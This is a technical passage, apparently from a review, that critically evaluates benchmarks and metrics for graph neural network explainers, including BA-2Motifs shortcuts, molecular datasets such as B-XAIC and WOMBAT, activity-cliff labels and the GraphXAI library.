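A GNN can even ignore the motif's shape completely. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of GNN on BA-2Motifs and three other synthetic datasets. In BA2grid, some graphs have a 3-by-3 grid and the rest have no motif. In GridHouse, some graphs have both a grid and a house and the rest have only one. In HouseColors, the label depends on whether a graph contains a green or a blue house. The best model of each kind classified every graph correctly, including those held back from training.

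In all but HouseColors, a second rule sorts the graphs perfectly by comparing the average number of links per node with a threshold. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a model can use this average to separate graphs with a house from graphs with a five-node cycle, without recognising a house. A house has six edges and the cycle has five, so a graph with a house has 26 edges in total and a graph with a cycle has 25. Both have 25 nodes, and each edge adds a link to two nodes, so the average is 2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08 with a house and 2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00 with a cycle.

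To find out which rule each model had learned, Fontanesi and colleagues scored the explanations against two ground truths. The first was the planted motif. The second consisted of the nodes with more than three links, since these raise the average. They scored nodes rather than edges, using AUROC. Two of the models, GIN and GC, learn separate weights for each round of message passing. The third, GESN, leaves its message-passing weights untrained. These are the results for BA-2Motifs:

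| Model | Explainer | AUROC against the motif | AUROC against nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Both explainers scored perfectly on GESN against the other ground truth, but would have seemed mediocre if judged only against the planted answer. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN had learned to use the average number of links, while GIN and GC had learned the planted rule.

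GIN's scores in the table support this, but GC's scores on BA-2Motifs fit the second rule slightly better with both explainers. The integrated gradients scores are also doubtful evidence. On GridHouse, integrated gradients agreed perfectly with the second rule for GIN and GC, while CAM agreed more with the planted motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that gradients tend to favour nodes with many links when all nodes have the same features. If so, some of the agreement comes from the explainer rather than the model.

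Counting edges confirms that the second rule, which uses average degree, separates the two classes. It is less certain which models use it, because the evidence comes from the same explainers that the datasets are supposed to test. A more direct test would add one edge to the base graph of a cycle example, far from the motif. This raises the average degree to 2.08 but leaves the cycle intact. A model that uses average degree should then switch its answer to "house", while a model that recognises the motif should not.

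These results may also help explain why rankings of explainers change so much between studies. Longa and colleagues found that explainers which worked well on some GNN architectures failed on others. If the architectures had learned different rules, a single ground truth could not have been right for all of them.

### Repairing the benchmark

One remedy is to remove the shortcut from the data. Both of the 2026 papers on counterfactual explainers use a variant of BA-2Motifs in which a third of the graphs are missing one motif edge and have a third label. The variant was meant to test whether models can handle incomplete motifs, but it also defeats the edge-counting rule. A graph whose house has lost an edge has 25 edges, the same as a graph with an intact cycle, so the number of edges can no longer separate the classes. Other shortcuts may remain. ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs,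 was also designed to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues had listed.

A benchmark can also accept more than one right answer. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduces a dataset in which a graph can contain several motifs, and argues that the best explanation of an optimal classifier is any one of them. It therefore reports a coverage rate for each motif, which is the share of that motif's edges that appear among the explainer's top-ranked edges. Suppose a graph contains two houses and an explainer returns six edges. The coverage rates are 1.0 and 0 if those edges make up one complete house, and 0.5 and 0.5 if they are half of each house. Recall over all 12 edges would be 0.5 in both cases, which would hide the difference. But this approach works only if the dataset's makers know all the valid answers, and nobody had listed the average number of links as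 one for BA-2Motifs.

In *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) take motifs from real graphs instead of planting them, because they consider planted motifs too easy and fear that such motifs make explainers look better than they are. Their method first colours each node by its type, such as carbon, then repeatedly updates the colour based on the colours of the node's neighbours. After three rounds, a node's colour summarises the pattern of links within three steps of it. A GNN with three rounds of ordinary message passing cannot tell apart patterns that have the same colour. The method looks for colours that occur in only one class, keeps the graphs in which this holds, and uses the matching pattern as the ground truth. The first release has 15 datasets made from collections of molecules, and the code can generate more than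 2,000.

This guarantees that a GNN can learn the pattern, which is not true of every motif that people might plant, but a particular GNN may not have learned it. The selected graphs may also differ in other ways, just as houses and cycles differ in their number of edges. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore call their patterns a proxy for the ground truth.

### What a low score can still show

Even with these remedies, researchers still need to check whether the trained model uses the motif. This is fairly easy with generated graphs, because researchers can make new examples. They can keep the base graph and swap the house for a cycle, which gives another graph like those in the training data. They can then keep the motif and change the base graph. If the prediction changes with the motif but not with the base graph, the model uses the motif. Removing the motif's edges one at a time would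 show whether the prediction depends on all of them.

A low score is much more informative once we have checked which edges the model uses. If the model needs all six edges of the house and ignores the rest of the graph, an explainer that ranks other edges higher has made a mistake. Low precision means the explainer marks edges the model does not use, and low recall means it misses edges the model uses.

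HouseColors comes close to this situation. The average number of links does not separate its classes, and integrated gradients and CAM both scored at least 0.94 against the planted houses on all three models. On GIN they each scored 0.99, but GNNExplainer scored 0.52, about the same as random scores. GIN must have been using the nodes of the houses, since the other two explainers found them, so the low score comes from GNNExplainer or its settings. The two high scores don't show that GIN recognises houses, because if the houses are the only green or blue things in the graph, a model can get every label right from colour alone.

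## Molecules whose right explanation can be computed

Planted motifs are placed in random graphs that resemble few real-world graphs. Molecules are real graphs, and software can find every copy of a chemical group in them. Researchers can so invent a rule about chemical groups, label real molecules by it, and compute which atoms make each label true. Two older molecular datasets that are still in use have no such rule, because their labels come from laboratory experiments.

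### Nitro and amino groups as the assumed answer

The MUTAG dataset (about 200 molecules) and the Mutagenicity dataset (4,337) record whether each compound causes mutations. The experiments did not identify which atoms were responsible, so researchers adopted the convention of treating a molecule's nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂) groups as the right explanation. *NICE* (2026), which proposes a new way of perturbing graphs to explain predictions, still follows this convention.

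Chemists treat these groups as warning signs, but *Explaining Chemical Toxicity using Missing Features* (2020) lists other known ones, including halogen atoms on carbon chains and systems of fused aromatic rings. According to *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026), mutagenicity also often depends on the structure around a group, which affects whether the group becomes reactive.

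An explainer could therefore get a low score for correctly showing that a GNN recognised a compound by its fused rings. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that nobody can be certain of the right explanations for such labels.

### Labels from rules about chemical groups

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing molecules that McCloskey and colleagues had labelled with invented rules. Under one rule, a molecule is positive if it contains fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). Another rule requires a benzene ring, a third requires an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl, and a fourth requires an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. The right explanation consists of the atoms in the required groups.

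Each dataset has 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups. For the fluorine and carbonyl rule, 1,200 have both, 1,200 have only fluorine, 1,200 have only a carbonyl and 1,200 have neither. A model that detected only one of these groups would be right 75 percent of the time, no better than always answering "no".

However, the balancing covers only the groups named in the rule. It did not stop McCloskey's network from learning a shortcut for the amine, ether and ring rule.

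A molecule can also contain several copies of a group. The benchmark accepts any one copy or all of them as the right answer, and uses whichever gives the explainer its highest score. Suppose a molecule has two benzene rings and eight other atoms, and an explainer assigns 1 to the six atoms of one ring and 0 to every other atom. Its AUROC is 0.75 if the right answer is both rings and 1.0 if it is only that ring, so the benchmark uses 1.0.

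One task predicts a number instead of a class. The Crippen model estimates how a compound divides itself between water and an oily solvent, which is related to its solubility, by adding up a fixed weight for each type of atom. A good explanation should therefore put the atoms in the same order as these weights. The benchmark measures this with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

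If an explainer orders five of the six pairs among four atoms the same way Crippen does, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues concede that a GNN might predict the total differently, but they think its accuracy makes this unlikely. The shortcut in McCloskey's network is a reason to be less confident.

The team tried 195 model configurations for each combination of architecture, explainer and task, and kept the most accurate tenth. Explanations from CAM and integrated gradients matched the rules best. CAM calculates how much each node's final numbers add to the score of the predicted class. Integrated gradients adds up gradients while the input changes step by step from a blank graph to the real one.

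Attention weights did poorly as explanations. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each node should give to each neighbour's message. A weight only controls how much of a message gets through, so it does not show whether the message raises or lowers the score of the predicted class. The team tested only one way of turning the weights into an explanation. Most other explainers also did worse on GATs, so the architecture may partly account for the poor result.

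Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend using CAM with a graph convolutional network. This advice may not hold for other data, since CAM was one of the least faithful explainers of such a network on *BAGEL*'s movie reviews. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also noticed that the explanations' agreement with the rules fell late in training, even when the model's accuracy on new molecules did not. The same explainer can therefore score differently on two equally accurate models.

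### Damaging the model on purpose

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested for explainers that mark the atoms in the rule regardless of what the model does. They trained a series of models, each with a different share of the training molecules' labels shuffled, from 0 to 100 percent. The performance-attribution relative correlation (PARC) is Kendall's tau, across these models, between performance on test molecules and the explainer's agreement with the rule.

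For example, suppose five increasingly damaged models have test scores of 0.98, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, and their explanations score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.50. Nine of the ten pairs of models have the same order in both lists and one does not, so PARC is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. An explainer that ignored the model would show no such relationship. CAM had the highest PARC overall.

A high PARC shows that the explanations depend on the model, but they could still be wrong about what a damaged model uses. For example, an explainer could get a high PARC by adding more random noise to the right answer as the model became less certain.

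In a second experiment, the team specified what the damaged model should use instead. The labels depended only on whether a molecule contained group P, but the team increased the share of positive training molecules that also contained group Q. The models became better at recognising molecules with both groups and worse at recognising those with P alone. A faithful explainer should then increasingly mark both groups, and CAM and integrated gradients did so most consistently. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provides, except when P and Q always occur together in training. A model might then use only Q, and marking both would be a mistake.

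### Molecules in which nothing should be marked

When labels depend on whether a molecule contains boron, no atom is responsible for the label of a boron-free molecule, so its ground-truth explanation is empty. AUROC is then undefined, because there is no correct atom to compare with the others and the formula becomes 0/0.

This affects most of the molecules in B-XAIC, the benchmark that Proszewska and colleagues built from 50,000 molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. It has seven yes-or-no tasks. Three ask whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or any halogen. The others ask whether it contains:

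- an indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-atom ring containing nitrogen;
- any of 480 patterns, known as PAINS, that cause false positives in drug screening;
- more than four rings;
- a ring of more than six atoms.

In the boron task, 97.8 percent of the molecules have an empty explanation.

B-XAIC separately scores molecules in which no atom matters more than the others. No atom's score should stand out in these molecules, so the null-explanation score is the share of them with no outlier atoms. An atom is an outlier if its score is below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the scores.

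Suppose nine atoms score 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.90. Q1 is 0.11 and Q3 is 0.13, so the allowed range is 0.08 to 0.16, and the explainer fails because of the last atom. It would also fail if that atom scored 0.17, though few people would notice the difference in a drawing. But an explainer that gave five atoms 0 and the other four 1 would pass, because the allowed range would be −1.5 to 2.5. Proszewska and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition for a reliable explanation, not a full measure of quality.

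For molecules that contain the pattern, the subgraph-explanation score is the ordinary AUROC. These are the average scores over the seven tasks for some of the explainers, applied to the atoms of a GIN, the most accurate model:

| Explainer | Null-explanation score | Subgraph-explanation score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
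| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| FastDnX | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The gradient-based methods guided backpropagation and integrated gradients are good at finding a pattern when it is present, but they also single out atoms in most molecules that lack it. The contrast can be even greater for bonds. PGExplainer had the highest subgraph-explanation score for bonds, at 0.72, but passed the null test on only 2 percent of molecules.

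The average of the two scores is a poor basis for choosing an explainer. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would get 1.0 on the null test and 0.5 on the other, for an average of 0.75. That would put it fourth among the 14 explainers tested on atoms, even though its scores wouldn't show which atoms matter. The benchmark's main results are therefore the two scores, not their average.

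*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) used B-XAIC to test SEAL, a self-explainable GNN that splits a molecule into fragments and sums their contributions to make its prediction. Its subgraph-explanation score was 0.96 for indoles, compared with 0.87 for the best explainer of a GIN, and 0.98 for counting rings, compared with 0.69. It did worse on boron (0.88, when several explainers got 1.00), because boron is often part of a larger fragment that SEAL cannot divide. For large rings it scored 0.34, below chance.

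Musiał and colleagues also ran some of the original explainers on their own GIN and got very different results. GNNExplainer averaged 0.51 over the seven tasks instead of 0.67, and deconvolution averaged 0.47 instead of 0.81. On halogens, deconvolution scored 0.07, so it ranked the halogens below almost every other atom. Reversing the sign of its scores would turn 0.07 into 0.93, so a different treatment of negative scores might account for some of the gap. Using the same dataset and type of model is not enough to make scores from different papers comparable.

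### Separating the model's errors from the explainer's

Proszewska and colleagues argue that their GIN is accurate enough for low scores to be attributed to the explainers. To check this, they replaced the atoms in the ground truth with carbon and ran the model again. Its F1 fell from nearly 1 to less than 0.01 on boron, phosphorus and halogens, so its predictions clearly depend on those atoms. On PAINS, F1 fell less, from 0.94 to 0.40, which suggests that the model often uses other information as well.

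On indoles, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.09. Eight of an indole's nine atoms are already carbon, so the test changed only the nitrogen. The drop shows that the model needs the nitrogen, but not that it uses the other eight atoms, which the ground truth also includes. Another test gives some support for the full pattern, because the model still recognised indoles almost perfectly in molecules made of randomly combined atoms.

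The model is also weaker on large rings than its weighted F1 of 0.93 suggests. This score averages the F1 of both classes, weighted by their size. Only 5.7 percent of the molecules have a large ring, so a model that always answered "no" would get about 0.92. The model's unweighted average is 0.70, so low explanation scores on this task may be mostly due to the model rather than the explanation methods.

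B-XAIC's appendix gives the strongest evidence that the explainers are not solely to blame. The Shapley value of an atom is the average change in the model's output when that atom is added to a partial molecule, taken over every possible order of adding the atoms. Explainers usually estimate this value, but Proszewska and colleagues calculated it exactly for small molecules. The exact values agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth on simple tasks, but much less on PAINS and large rings, with an AUROC as low as 0.10 for some PAINS molecules. Estimation error cannot have caused this disagreement, so either the model does not follow the rule or it responds strangely to partial molecules.

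Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed the uncertainty about the model by setting the weights of 14 GNNs by hand instead of training them. Each GNN detects one chemical pattern, and the team found no errors in tests on millions of real molecules. They left out patterns containing rings, which ordinary message passing cannot always detect.

Each network has two versions, which differ only in how they combine the atoms' final numbers into a prediction. For 11 of the 14 networks in one version, integrated gradients ranked every atom in the pattern above every other atom in all the positive molecules tested. In the other version it did so for only one network, although the predictions were equally accurate. This is partly because the second version takes the maximum over all atoms, so if a molecule contains several copies of a pattern, the gradient reaches only one. WOMBAT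 counts the other copies as missed, while the 2020 benchmark would have accepted the explanation. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than random scores in either version.

All the explainers that Matuszek and colleagues tested on molecules without the pattern passed the null test, except for one failure by PGExplainer in 140,000 molecules. Integrated gradients never failed, although it passed on only 39 percent of molecules with the trained GIN in B-XAIC. The hand-built networks ignore incomplete patterns, whereas a trained network's output probably shifts a little with many atoms. If so, the uneven scores in B-XAIC may describe the GIN accurately, because the empty ground truth fits the rule but not the trained model.

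Hand-set weights differ from trained ones, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank explainers. Researchers can use it to show that a failure is possible and to trace its cause, but not to determine how common the failure is in trained GNNs.

### Pairs of similar molecules with different activity

Few real properties follow a rule as simple as "contains boron". A drug's potency, for example, can depend on its three-dimensional shape and on how distant groups interact. Some researchers therefore derive approximate explanations from activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different potencies.

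*GraphCliff* (2025) describes two molecules that differ only in that one has a CH₂ group where the other has a carbonyl. The carbonyl makes the second molecule about 31 times less potent. The natural assumption is that the changed atoms caused the difference, so they are usually labeled positive in the more potent molecule and negative in the less potent one, while the shared core is labeled neutral.

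Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, used such pairs for 350 proteins. Their main metric, global direction, averages the explainer's scores over the changed atoms in each molecule and counts the explanation as correct if the more potent molecule has the higher average. If the CH₂ scores −0.3 and the carbonyl atoms average −0.5, the explanation counts as correct, even though the CH₂ should have had a positive score.

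They prefer this metric because an atom's label can depend on which two molecules are compared. Suppose molecule B is ten times as potent as A but a tenth as potent as C, and all three differ at the same place. B's atoms there are labeled positive in the pair with A and negative in the pair with C.

The best global direction came from a random forest, an older type of model made of many decision trees, explained by masking one atom at a time, and no GNN explainer matched it. Amara and colleagues narrowed the gap by training GNNs to predict the difference in potency from the changed atoms alone. This improved global direction for 60 to 66 percent of the proteins, depending on the explainer, but the average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 is a tenfold difference in potency. The training also builds in the assumption that the metric tests, so some improvement is unsurprising.

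Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization*. They argue that the connection between the core and the changed part may also affect potency. When they trained GNNs on both parts, predictions for six cancer-related proteins became more accurate. They still scored explanations with the usual labels, in which the core is neutral.

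*Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* looked at the core directly in 298 pairs of antibiotics. In 69 percent of the pairs, a GNN's explanations gave the two molecules' cores different scores, and that difference could account for the difference in activity. For a random forest, the figure was 92 percent. These explanations may be wrong, but the usual labels would count against them even if they were right.

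Scoring an explainer against labels from activity cliffs also mixes the model's errors with the explainer's. van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 prediction methods on data for 30 drug targets, and all 24 methods struggled with activity cliffs. If a model wrongly predicts that the carbonyl version is more potent, a faithful explainer should get the direction wrong too.

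Invented rules are better for finding faults in explainers. An explainer that cannot find a boron atom the model demonstrably relies on is unlikely to do better on toxicity, but one that finds it may still fail on a property that depends on many interacting groups. Activity cliffs are more useful to a chemist who wants to know whether a model and explainer together can suggest which part of a drug to change.

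The pairs could also test faithfulness if researchers replaced the measured difference in potency with the model's predicted difference. The explainer would then have to account for the change in the model's output, whether or not the prediction was right. Both molecules are real, so the model would not have to process a graph with missing pieces.

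## GraphXAI: generated graphs and a shared library

Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers tested their explainers in the same way, which is rare. Suppose a molecule has 20 atoms, six of which form the benzene ring that an explanation should mark, and an explainer ranks those six above all the others. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) keeps as many top-ranked atoms as the right answer contains, so this explainer would get a perfect Jaccard index of 1.0. The same ranking would get 5/6, or 0.83, if researchers kept the top quarter of the atoms (five), and 6/10, or 0.6, if they kept the top half (ten).

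Models and settings matter too. Musiał and colleagues got very different results when they reran B-XAIC's explainers on their own GIN.

If everyone used the same graphs, trained models and cut-offs, any difference between two scores would have to come from the explainers. Shared datasets also make it harder to test a new explainer only on the one or two graphs that suit it. But a fault in a shared dataset can affect every study that uses it. BA-Shapes was already a shared dataset in practice, and researchers who copied it also reproduced the problems of planted motifs.

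Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, tried to provide shared data without those faults. Their GraphXAI library contains the synthetic graph generator ShapeGGen, four collections of molecules with ground-truth explanations, and three graphs about credit and bail decisions without them. It also includes eight explainers, code for drawing their output, and a set of scores.

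### How ShapeGGen builds a graph

ShapeGGen produces one large graph in which a GNN has to label each node:

1. It creates many small subgraphs. Each starts as a motif, such as a house, and grows by adding nodes that tend to link to nodes with many links already.
2. It joins the subgraphs with extra edges, so that every node has between one and K motifs next to it. A motif is next to a node if at least one of the motif's nodes is a direct neighbour.
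3. It labels each node with the number of motifs next to it, minus one. With K = 2, label 0 means one motif and label 1 means two.
4. It gives each node a list of features. Some are informative, meaning that they correlate with the label, and the rest are noise.
5. It records the ground truth, which consists of the motif nodes within reach of the GNN, the edges between them, and the informative features.

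The standard version, SG-Base, has 1,200 subgraphs built around house motifs, with 11 nodes each on average. Of its 13,150 nodes, 8,768 have label 1 (two motifs), so a model that always predicted label 1 would be right two-thirds of the time.

Researchers can adjust several properties of the graph:

- **Size.** They choose the number of subgraphs and their average size.
- **Degree distribution.** Larger subgraphs produce a few nodes with very many links. SG-Base has this pattern, as do the library's two credit graphs.
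- **Homophily.** This is the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features. A negative setting makes linked nodes dissimilar (heterophily).
- **Feature informativeness.** SG-Base has 4 informative features out of 11. Other versions have 8 out of 11 and 4 out of 21.
- **Fairness.** One feature stands for a protected attribute such as gender or race. ShapeGGen sets it to match the label, then flips it with a chosen probability. At 0.5 the feature is unrelated to the label. In a version called SG-Unfair the probability is 0.75, so the feature usually contradicts the label and a model can use it to predict.

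According to Agarwal and colleagues, this design avoids three of the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described: trivial answers, badly trained models and redundant evidence. Random explanations score poorly on SG-Base, but this is weak evidence that the answers aren't trivial, because the simple method that did well on older datasets was PageRank. Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping links between subgraphs rare to help the GNN learn the task, since short paths between nodes hurt its performance.

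Redundancy is harder to rule out. Four of the features predict the label by design, so a model can get some labels right without using the motifs. Every node has at least one motif next to it, so a model only needs to detect a second one and can otherwise predict "one". For a GNN with three layers, the published definition of the ground truth also includes every motif within three steps of the node, although only motifs one step away affect the label. A faithful explanation of a perfect model could therefore leave out the distant motifs and receive a lower accuracy score.

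### The library's five scores

Before scoring, Agarwal and colleagues reduce each explanation to its top-ranked 25 percent of nodes, edges or features.

Graph explanation accuracy (GEA) is the Jaccard index between the explanation and the ground truth. If there are several right answers, such as two benzene rings in one molecule, GEA uses the one that fits best:

GEA = max over right answers of Jaccard(explanation, right answer)

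The library's measure of faithfulness, GEF, needs no right answer. Despite its name (graph explanation faithfulness), it measures unfaithfulness, so lower is better. Let p be the model's class probabilities for the full input, and q its probabilities when only the marked elements keep their original values:

GEF = 1 − exp(−KL), where KL = sum over classes of p × log(p / q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If p is 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and q is 0.6 and 0.4, KL is 0.23 and GEF is 0.20. If the model is certain about the full input, GEF is 1 minus the probability the model still gives the same class.

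Graph explanation stability (GES) is another score with a misleading name, because higher values mean less stability. It compares the explanation of a graph with the explanations of slightly altered copies, counting only alterations that leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged:

GES = max over altered copies of D(original explanation, new explanation)

D is the cosine distance. If two explanations each mark four nodes and share three, D is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

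The two remaining scores are about fairness. Counterfactual fairness mismatch (GECF) is the cosine distance between the explanations before and after a change to the protected feature. GECF should be low if the model ignores that feature and high if the model relies on it, so interpreting the score requires knowing whether the model uses the feature.

Group fairness mismatch (GEGF) uses statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often the model gives them a particular prediction:

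GEGF = |gap with full inputs − gap with explanations only|

If the model approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, the gap is 0.10. If it approves 58 and 55 percent when given only the explanations, the gap is 0.03 and GEGF is 0.07. The explanations would then make the model look fairer than it is.

Several of these ideas come from *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022), which measured faithfulness, stability and fairness on nine real datasets without using ground truth. Randomly chosen edges sometimes matched or beat the explainers on faithfulness and group fairness, so any table of such scores needs a random baseline.

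### What the scores showed

These are the accuracy and unfaithfulness scores for explanations that mark nodes, on SG-Base and on Benzene, a set of 12,000 molecules in which the GNN has to detect benzene rings:

| Explainer | SG-Base, GEA (higher is better) | SG-Base, GEF (lower is better) | Benzene, GEA | Benzene, GEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.262 |
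| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.551 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.205 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.154 | 0.433 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.169 | 0.375 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

On SG-Base, SubgraphX was best on both scores. Its accuracy was still modest, with a Jaccard index of 0.32, which for two sets of equal size means that only about half their members match. Three of the eight explainers were less accurate than random choice. PGExplainer was the most stable, with a GES of 0.217, although an explainer that always returned the same answer would be even more stable.

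The results change when the explanations consist of edges. SubgraphX was again the most accurate (0.271), but its GEF of 0.548 was worse than that of random edges (0.419). PGExplainer had the best GEF (0.171) but was less accurate than random edges. Its edge results look suspicious because its instability and counterfactual mismatch were both exactly 1.000 with no variation, which could happen if it often returned empty explanations.

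For feature explanations, every method had a GEF between 0.015 and 0.017, and random features had 0.016. Agarwal and colleagues call these explanations highly faithful. But random features did equally well, so the score reflects the model more than the explanations, because the model's output barely changed whichever features were kept.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared versions of the synthetic graph. Explanations were about 56 percent more faithful on the homophilic version than on the heterophilic one, and about 60 percent less unfaithful when the motif was a triangle instead of a house. The triangle version also had slightly larger subgraphs and less informative features, so the motif alone may not account for the difference. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since the text gives an average GEF of 0.75 for graphs with large explanations, while the eight explainers in the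 table for SG-Base, which also uses houses, average 0.48.

In the fairness tests, changing the protected feature had little effect on most explainers' explanations, even in SG-Unfair, where that feature helps to predict the label. Agarwal and colleagues rate PGMExplainer best on SG-Unfair because its explanations did change. But on SG-Base, where the protected feature is unrelated to the label, PGMExplainer had a GECF of 0.791, slightly above the 0.763 of random explanations, so its explanations seem to change a lot whether or not the feature helps to predict the label.

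### Why accuracy and faithfulness disagree on Benzene

Across the eight explainers tested on Benzene, those that matched the ring better tended to have worse GEF scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. SubgraphX was the most accurate, but its GEF was the same as that of random atoms. Integrated gradients had by far the best GEF but found the ring less often than random choice did.

The cut-off is probably part of the cause. Molecules in this dataset have 20.6 atoms on average, so the top 25 percent is about five atoms, while a benzene ring has six. Even an explainer that ranked all six ring atoms highest would have to leave one out. Its accuracy could not exceed 0.83, and the model would receive an incomplete ring, which it might well not classify as benzene.

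If the model predicted "no ring" with certainty for every reduced molecule, GEF would be 1 for molecules with a ring and 0 for the others. In a test set where about half the molecules have a ring, the average would be close to 0.5. SubgraphX and random atoms both score 0.513, so the reduced molecules may not have contained a ring in either case.

This doesn't explain why integrated gradients did so well. GEF may favour that method by design, because integrated gradients usually starts from a blank input and GEF similarly blanks out everything except the marked atoms. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares several starting points for integrated gradients, and a similar comparison on Benzene could show how much the result depends on starting from a blank input.

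The model may have learned a shortcut, as the network of McCloskey and colleagues did, instead of detecting rings. In that case, integrated gradients could have explained the model correctly even though its explanation didn't match the chemistry. Integrated gradients is unlikely to be bad at finding patterns in general, given its results elsewhere. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, who built the Benzene task, found it among the best methods at recovering their rules, and it located patterns better than SubgraphX on B-XAIC.

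SubgraphX's accuracy may also come partly from its search for connected pieces of a graph, since a ring is a compact connected piece. In GraphXAI's fluoride–carbonyl dataset, where the right answer consists of separate groups, SubgraphX's accuracy was 0.008, far below the 0.087 for randomly chosen atoms. GradCAM's accuracy fell from 0.291 on Benzene to 0.005. Both methods would get such results if they tended to mark carbon rings regardless of the task. A fairer baseline for SubgraphX would be a random connected piece of the same size.

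The reported random baseline of 0.108 is also puzzling, because five atoms drawn at random from 20 have an average Jaccard index of about 0.17 with a six-atom ring. Counting molecules without a ring as zeros could explain the lower figure. If about half the test molecules had no ring, the highest possible accuracy would be near 0.42, and SubgraphX's 0.371 would be much better than it looks.

Someone choosing an explainer for this task would therefore pick SubgraphX if they used the task-specific metric, accuracy, and integrated gradients if they used the task-agnostic one. The choice should depend on whether the model uses the benzene ring, which neither score can establish. Researchers could test this by replacing one ring carbon with nitrogen, so that the ring is no longer benzene, and checking whether the prediction changes. If it does, accuracy is the better guide, and integrated gradients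 has missed something the model uses. If it doesn't, a low accuracy score is not evidence against an explainer.

GEF also needs checking, which researchers could do by keeping the complete ring, blanking out the rest of the molecule, and seeing whether the model still detects benzene. If the model doesn't, GEF will penalise the right explanation. On most real datasets nobody knows the right explanation, so this check is impossible and only scores like GEF are available. The Benzene results are a reason not to choose an explainer by such a score alone.

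GraphXAI's other molecular datasets are less useful, and even in this shared library, a dataset's name is not enough to identify the data someone used. Its "MUTAG" is a filtered version of the larger Mutagenicity dataset, reduced from 4,337 molecules to the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of five chemical groups. The filter makes the labels fit the assumed explanation, but no explainer had an accuracy above 0.085. The paper gives two sizes for its alkane–carbonyl dataset, 1,125 molecules in the text and 4,326 in a table.

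### Benchmarks derived from real molecules

ShapeGGen's motifs are still regular shapes chosen by people. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Scarcity of Benchmarks for Graph XAI*, instead took patterns from real molecules. The paper on colouring nodes by their surroundings is a later version of this one, with a new title. Their collection, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets of 901 to 5,872 molecules each.

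After colouring the atoms, the method counts how many molecules in each of two classes contain each colour. The best candidates are colours that are common in one class and rare in the other. The method then builds a dataset in one of two ways:

- **One pattern.** It keeps molecules of one class that contain the colour and molecules of the other class that don't. Ten of the 15 datasets are of this kind.
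- **Two patterns.** It picks a colour for each class and keeps only molecules that contain their own class's colour and not the other's. The remaining five datasets are of this kind.

If the chosen colour took two rounds to compute, the ground truth is every atom with that colour and all atoms within two steps of it. In one of the paper's examples, the pattern corresponds to a chain of three carbon atoms. Many patterns have no chemical meaning, and the original label, such as activity against a type of cancer cell, is used only to choose which molecules to keep.

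This ground truth is valid in that the pattern separates the classes perfectly and a GNN with enough rounds of message passing can learn it. A particular GNN may still base its predictions on something else.

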